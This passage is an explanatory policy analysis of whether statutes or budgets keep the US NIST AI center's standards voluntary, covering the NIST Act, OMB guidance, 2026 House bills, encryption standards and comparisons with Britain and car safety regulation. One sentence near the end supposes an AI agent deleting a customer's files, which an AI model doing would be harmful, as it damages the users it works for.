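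If Congress had given the center $27 million in 2026 and officials had imposed the same restrictions, the center could have tested more models and helped developers fix more weaknesses. That work would have been valuable even if the public never read the results. But Burns would still have been gone within a week, and the tests of Mythos Preview would still have appeared only in the appendix to a report on a Chinese model. With permission to publish and no extra money, the center could have released those results in a separate report.

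## Is it the law or the budget that keeps NIST from setting AI requirements?

The law keeps NIST's AI documents voluntary, and a larger budget would not change that. Funding has more effect on how detailed the documents are and how soon they appear. Congress wrote the law before NIST had an AI center, and legislators who want to spend far more on the center still want its work to be voluntary. The legal barrier is lower for federal agencies, because the Commerce Secretary can already make some NIST standards binding on them.

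### What the statutes tell NIST to do

NIST's general powers come from the NIST Act, which Congress rewrote in 1988 when it gave the agency its present name. Under the act, as codified in the U.S. Code, NIST is to "assist" industry with measurement, "advise" government and industry on technical problems, and "cooperate" with private organizations in establishing voluntary consensus standards. None of the listed functions lets NIST order a company to use a test or punish one that refuses.

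The NIST Act does leave room for detail, so it isn't the reason when a NIST document on AI is vague. The act lets NIST develop methods for testing many kinds of systems and do research on test methods for computers. NIST could therefore publish a full procedure for testing medical chatbots under its existing powers.

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which became law in March 1996, requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies. An agency may depart from this rule if such a standard would be unlawful or impractical, but it must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. In Circular A-119, its guidance on applying the rule, OMB (2016) says that if a private body is likely to finish a suitable standard in time, an agency should take part in that work instead of writing its own. If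 no suitable standard exists, the agency may develop one.

That exception could cover much of AI testing, which has few standards. But NIST is already contributing to 15 international AI standards projects, and the circular favors waiting for such projects over competing with them.

Neither the 1995 act nor the circular prevents regulation. OMB leaves agencies free to use whatever regulatory powers Congress has given them, including the power to decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulator with authority over medical devices could still write a detailed rule for medical chatbots, but NIST cannot, because Congress never gave it comparable authority.

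In the section of the U.S. Code most specific to AI, which dates from January 1, 2021, Congress told NIST to develop a "voluntary risk management framework" and barred the framework from requiring particular products or services. Congress also told NIST to help develop "standards and specifications" for AI, so it expected some of the work to be precise.

| Date | Event | Effect on NIST's role |
|---|---|---|
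| 1988 | Congress rewrites the NIST Act | NIST assists, advises and cooperates |
| March 1996 | The technology transfer act becomes law | Agencies normally use private consensus standards |
| December 2014 | Congress amends the NIST Act on cybersecurity | NIST supports voluntary, industry-led standards |
| January 2016 | OMB revises Circular A-119 | The preference for private standards continues |
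| January 2021 | Congress passes the AI section | The AI framework is voluntary |
| 2023 | The Biden administration sets up the AI center | NIST begins testing advanced models |
| FY2024 | The center receives its first $10 million | – |

NIST's voluntary role predates the AI center's small budget, so that budget cannot be the original cause. But saving money was one reason the government preferred private standards long before anyone worried about funding AI tests. The first goal in OMB's circular is to eliminate the government's cost of developing its own standards, and the 1995 act tells agencies to join standards committees only where this is compatible with their "budget resources".

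The 2021 law is harder to explain by a lack of money, because the legislators who made the framework voluntary were planning for a growing AI program. Congress authorized $64.0 million for NIST's AI work in FY2021, rising by 10 percent a year to $93.7 million in FY2025. NIST's AI line received $51.0 million in FY2025, 54 percent of the authorized amount. Congress often authorizes more than it appropriates, and the two figures may not cover exactly the same work.

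### How a shortage could lead to general advice

A tight budget gives managers good reasons to write general guidance. If a detailed test for one use of AI took four NIST scientists a year, plus $500,000 for computing and for experts to write the questions, it would cost about $1.3 million at the salary and benefit costs in NIST's FY2027 request. Tests for ten uses, such as medical advice, hiring and lending, would cost about $13 million, more than the AI center's annual budget. One general framework could cover all ten uses.

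NIST would also have to keep the detailed tests up to date. Developers might train their models on the questions, or the models might improve until nearly all of them passed. NIST would then have to write new questions and repeat the trials. A framework with instructions such as "measure performance regularly" needs far less revision.

The shortage could also affect the law. A legislator who doubts that NIST has the staff to write sound rules, inspect companies and defend its decisions in court may prefer not to give it the power to regulate. NIST's lack of authority would then result partly from its lack of money, and a reader could not separate the two from the statutes alone.

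The AI Security and Innovation Act, Representative Obernolte's bill on the AI center, provides some support for this. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary study whether the center needs "additional authority" and how much funding it should have. The sponsors evidently saw the two questions as related. But the study is optional, and the bill does not guarantee new powers if the center grows.

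If the center is denied authority mainly because it is weak, proposals to strengthen it should also give it more authority. The 2026 bills allow a partial test of this.

### More money on the same terms

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved ten bills on AI and data centers. Seven of them would give NIST work:

| Bill | NIST's task | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act | Voluntary guidelines on preparing federal data for training AI | 29–0 |
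| AI Security and Innovation Act | Voluntary testing agreements and support for voluntary standards | 29–0 |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | A voluntary program for reporting and tracking flaws | 29–0 |
| READ AI Models Act | A pilot program on voluntary resources for documenting models | 35–0 |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Research and support for standards on the origin of digital content | 35–0 |
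| Workforce for AI Trust Act | A national framework of skills for AI work | 35–0 |
| Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act | Better measures of data centers' energy and water use | 34–1 |

The committee's summaries describe no new duty for AI developers. Members offered and then withdrew amendments on child safety, disclosure to users and screen time, but even the screen-time amendment called for voluntary standards.

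The bill on the AI center is the most explicit. Under the heading "Prohibition on regulations", it gives the center's director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The center would test a company's models under a voluntary agreement. It would also study whether companies were adopting standards voluntarily and what was stopping those that weren't.

The bill would also bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a company's related activities using information the company gave the center. Congress included a similar ban in its 2014 cybersecurity amendment. The aim is presumably to encourage candor, since a developer has reason to share less if it expects its test results to reach a regulator. That argument for a voluntary center would apply whatever the center's budget.

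According to the committee's summary, Obernolte's withdrawn $100 million amendment would have changed only the amount. FedScoop reports that the draft Great American AI Act would also authorize $100 million a year, but the center would still write voluntary guidelines. Even five times the $20 million in the committee's bill would therefore give the center no more power over developers.

This is fairly good evidence against the idea that Congress is withholding authority until NIST can afford to use it. But even $100 million may be too little for a regulator, and the Science Committee mainly oversees research agencies, so members who want binding rules may pursue them elsewhere. Roll Call describes a broader draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its provisions on the safety of the most advanced models could create duties that another agency enforces.

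The committee's version of the center's bill would expire five years after enactment. Congress would then have to decide whether to renew the center, and could reconsider the center's powers at the same time.

### Encryption standards that agencies must follow

NIST's encryption standards are exact, and much of the government must follow them. Each standard specifies every step of a calculation so that one company's product can decode what another's has encoded, and a product that changes any step does not meet the standard.

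The Commerce Secretary, not NIST, decides whether NIST's security standards for federal agencies become binding. Under the U.S. Code's *Computer standards program*, NIST develops the standards, takes public comments and sends each proposed standard to the Secretary with a recommendation on how far it should be compulsory. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities for Federal information systems standards* gives the Secretary six months to decide. Once the Secretary makes a standard "compulsory and binding", agencies and the contractors that run systems for them must follow it. The president may reject or change it. National security systems follow separate rules.

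Private companies outside these arrangements are free to ignore the standards, but many adopt them because they sell to the government or want their products to work with other companies' products.

NIST can evidently write precise specifications without a huge budget. Its whole cybersecurity and privacy program, which covers much more than encryption, received $88.0 million for FY2026, according to NIST, about 1.6 times the AI budget line. The staffing gap is larger, with 186 planned FTE against 82 for AI. NIST has also worked on encryption for decades, so part of its advantage there is experience that Congress could not buy for the AI program in a single year.

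Encryption is easier to specify than good behavior by an AI model. A laboratory can test an encryption product by giving it a known input and checking whether the output is correct. It cannot test this way whether a chatbot gave a parent sensible advice, because several answers might be acceptable and experts might disagree about which is worst.

The legal arrangement may be more relevant to AI than the technical one. In 2022 Congress added facial recognition to the same program, directing NIST to develop performance standards and guidelines for high-risk biometric identification systems. Modern facial recognition is a form of AI, so Congress has already put AI standards for this use on a path that can lead to a binding rule for agencies.

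A chatbot that a federal agency runs is presumably also a federal information system, so the Secretary could probably make a NIST security standard for it compulsory without a new act of Congress. NIST develops such standards when a statute requires them or the government has a compelling cybersecurity need, according to its *FIPS General Information*. A security standard for AI agents could plausibly meet that test, but NIST would first have to finish a suitable one, and the Secretary would have to be willing to impose it. For the government's own AI, scarce specialists and political choice are probably bigger obstacles than the law.

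Legislators can also require agencies or companies to follow a document that NIST has already written, and NIST needs no extra money or authority for them to do so. Representative Ted Lieu proposed a bill that would require federal agencies to use the AI Risk Management Framework (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). According to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, state legislatures are writing voluntary frameworks such as NIST's into legal requirements for companies.

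A company bound by the framework could comply by holding meetings and keeping good records, without measuring how often its model gives dangerous advice.

### Semiconductor money with conditions attached

Congress can also build up NIST quickly when it wants to. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for semiconductor manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research. The Commerce Department placed the program's offices in NIST, which had never handled subsidies on that scale, and hired new staff to run them.

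The subsidies came with enforceable conditions. A company that takes a grant must, for example, limit its expansion of chip manufacturing in China for ten years, and the government can demand the money back if the company breaks the agreement. The Commerce Secretary has the power to impose these terms, but people at NIST negotiated the awards and monitored the companies.

Congress gave this work to the department despite NIST's small size. It provided the money and legal authority together and let the department hire staff afterward. It could do the same for AI.

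The act also allowed NIST to set up testbeds, where researchers can try out AI systems and look for weaknesses, but it left the AI framework voluntary. In the same act, Congress ordered the facial recognition standards and gave the Commerce Secretary the power, previously held by OMB, to make computer security standards binding on agencies. NIST had the same resources in each case, so a general lack of resources cannot explain why Congress treated the subjects differently.

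Subsidy conditions are not general regulation, however, because a chip company that dislikes the terms can decline the money, and a leading AI developer may have no federal grant to lose. The program also needed lawyers and financial analysts more than measurement scientists, and hiring lawyers and analysts would not have given Congress a reliable test for AI models. The dismissals of 2025, which fell heavily on the semiconductor staff, showed that an administration can also shrink a new program quickly.

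### The British institute and the car safety agency

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the American center's budget, but it is not a regulator either. It tests models with developers' cooperation and cannot forbid a company to release one. The extra money has let it hire more staff and produce more visible findings, so resources affect what a testing body can do, but they have not given the institute legal power over developers.

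Britain is only one case, and it has a different legislature and a smaller AI industry. British ministers may have reasons for keeping cooperation with the institute voluntary that would not persuade Americans. The British case shows that a generous budget does not automatically lead to authority, but it does not show what Congress would do if NIST were generously funded.

ABC News contrasts the AI center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The agency can do this because Congress passed a car safety law in 1966 that requires the government to set standards for new vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their cars comply, and the agency checks some of them and can order recalls.

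One agency can therefore both test and regulate. The highway agency also needs money for its tests, but it could not order recalls without a statute, however large its laboratory budget.

Cars are in some ways easier to regulate than AI models. The 1966 law requires standards in "objective terms", and engineers can measure the force on a dummy's chest on the same scale in every crash test. A car model also changes slowly, while a developer may update a chatbot several times a year.

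Another difference is that the highway agency can buy a car from a dealer, but the AI center needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. A larger budget would not remove this weakness, but a law could, by requiring developers to provide access before release.

### Four combinations of money and authority

NIST could have more money, more authority, both or neither. The table describes its AI work in each case.

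| | Few resources | Ample resources |
|---|---|---|
| No power to regulate | General guidance, a limited number of tests and help for standards committees; NIST is here now | Detailed tests for many uses, with frequent updates, which companies may ignore; Britain's institute is closest |
| Power to regulate | Binding rules that rely heavily on private standards, with few checks on compliance | Detailed binding rules, independent tests and regular enforcement; the car safety agency is closest |

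More money would help even without new legal authority. If NIST published a good test for medical chatbots, hospitals could refuse to buy products without a score, and insurers could charge more to cover those products. Developers would then have a strong commercial reason to take the test, even though no law required it. This works best where buyers are well informed, and would do less to protect people who use a free chatbot at home or people harmed by a stranger using an AI model.

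A regulator with authority but little money would not necessarily write vague rules. It can adopt a private standard by naming it in a regulation, a practice that OMB's circular encourages. One paragraph could make a 40-page testing procedure compulsory, and the regulator would not have to write the procedure. But it would depend on a standards committee to produce a suitable one, and companies have much influence on those committees.

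Enforcement would soon strain a small budget. If the regulator used the medical chatbot test described earlier and each physician spent three minutes on an answer, two physicians would need 100 hours to grade 1,000 answers. At $150 an hour, grading each test would cost $15,000. Testing 200 chatbots twice a year would cost $6 million, or 60 percent of the AI center's FY2026 budget, before any spending on computing, lawyers or resolving disagreements between the physicians.

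The regulator could instead test 20 chatbots twice a year for $600,000 and rely on developers to certify the others, much as the car safety agency does. Even the present center could afford that. With less money, the regulator would find fewer violations, but it could still regulate.

### Is the small budget a political choice?

Congress decides both what NIST may do and how much it may spend, so the distinction between law and budget can seem artificial. Congress could have appropriated the full $93.7 million it authorized for FY2025, and it also set the $10 million ceiling on the AI center for FY2026. On this view, low funding is another way Congress chooses to keep NIST weak.

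This is partly true, but the politics of the two decisions differ. Several people who want more money for the center also want it to remain voluntary. Babin, for example, wanted to increase its funding but supported a bill that denies it regulatory power. Lutnick praised NIST's scientists at a confirmation hearing in early 2025 and recommended a "light-touch model" for AI, as Meyer reported. He wanted American standards that the rest of the world would follow, which is an ambitious goal for NIST but does not require it to regulate anyone.

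NIST has no power to regulate AI companies, so Congress doesn't need to keep its budget small to prevent it from doing so. A small budget mainly reduces the number and quality of the center's voluntary tests. Some legislators may want that, but many probably just had other uses for the money. Appropriators must weigh NIST against the other agencies in the same bill. Legislators voting on a regulatory bill face different questions, such as which companies must comply and what happens if they don't.

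Part of the shortage also arose after Congress had provided the money. NIST left a quarter of its FY2025 AI appropriation uncommitted, and AI companies can outbid it for specialists. These are reasons to treat capacity as a separate constraint, even if political decisions caused much of the shortage.

### Is AI measurement ready for precise rules?

The science of measuring AI may be too young to support detailed requirements, regardless of NIST's budget or authority. Experts sometimes disagree about what to measure, and a high score on written questions may be a poor predictor of how a model behaves during a long task. If the government requires a poor test, companies will spend money on passing it, and the public may trust a product more than it should.

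A precise rule can also become useless quickly. In January, a regulator might choose 500 questions and require a score of 60 percent, when good models answer about 40 percent correctly. If nearly every model scores 95 percent by December, the rule no longer separates safe products from unsafe ones. NIST's preference for general methods may therefore reflect sound scientific judgment as well as thrift.

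The bill on the AI center gives officials 180 days to define the AI systems it covers, based on the systems' capabilities and their importance for national or economic security, and lets them update the definition later. They must also run a research program to measure what AI systems can and cannot do over time. These provisions suggest that the sponsors see measurement as unfinished, but the bill does not give immature science as the reason for denying the center regulatory power.

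Some useful requirements do not depend on precise tests. A developer can disclose where its training data came from, or report that its AI agent deleted a customer's files, before scientists agree on how to measure safety. If scientific uncertainty were the main reason standards are voluntary, we might expect legislators to make documentation and reporting compulsory first and leave performance tests until later. But the June bills kept documentation and flaw reporting voluntary too. Immature science therefore explains the missing test procedures better than it explains the lack of legal duties.

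More money would help with some of the scientific problems. For example, NIST could hire more experts to check whether graders agree. Other work takes time even with good funding. In January 2017 Congress told NIST to identify or develop encryption standards that could resist quantum computers. NIST published the first three final standards in August 2024, more than seven years later, even though the field has precise mathematical definitions and an established community of experts.

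AI researchers may not have seven years before the systems change. To learn whether a chatbot test predicts harm to patients, for instance, NIST might follow 50 hospitals for a year and compare their chatbots' scores with the mistakes that doctors later find. Doubling the budget could pay for 100 hospitals, but the study would still take a year, and by then many would probably be using newer models.
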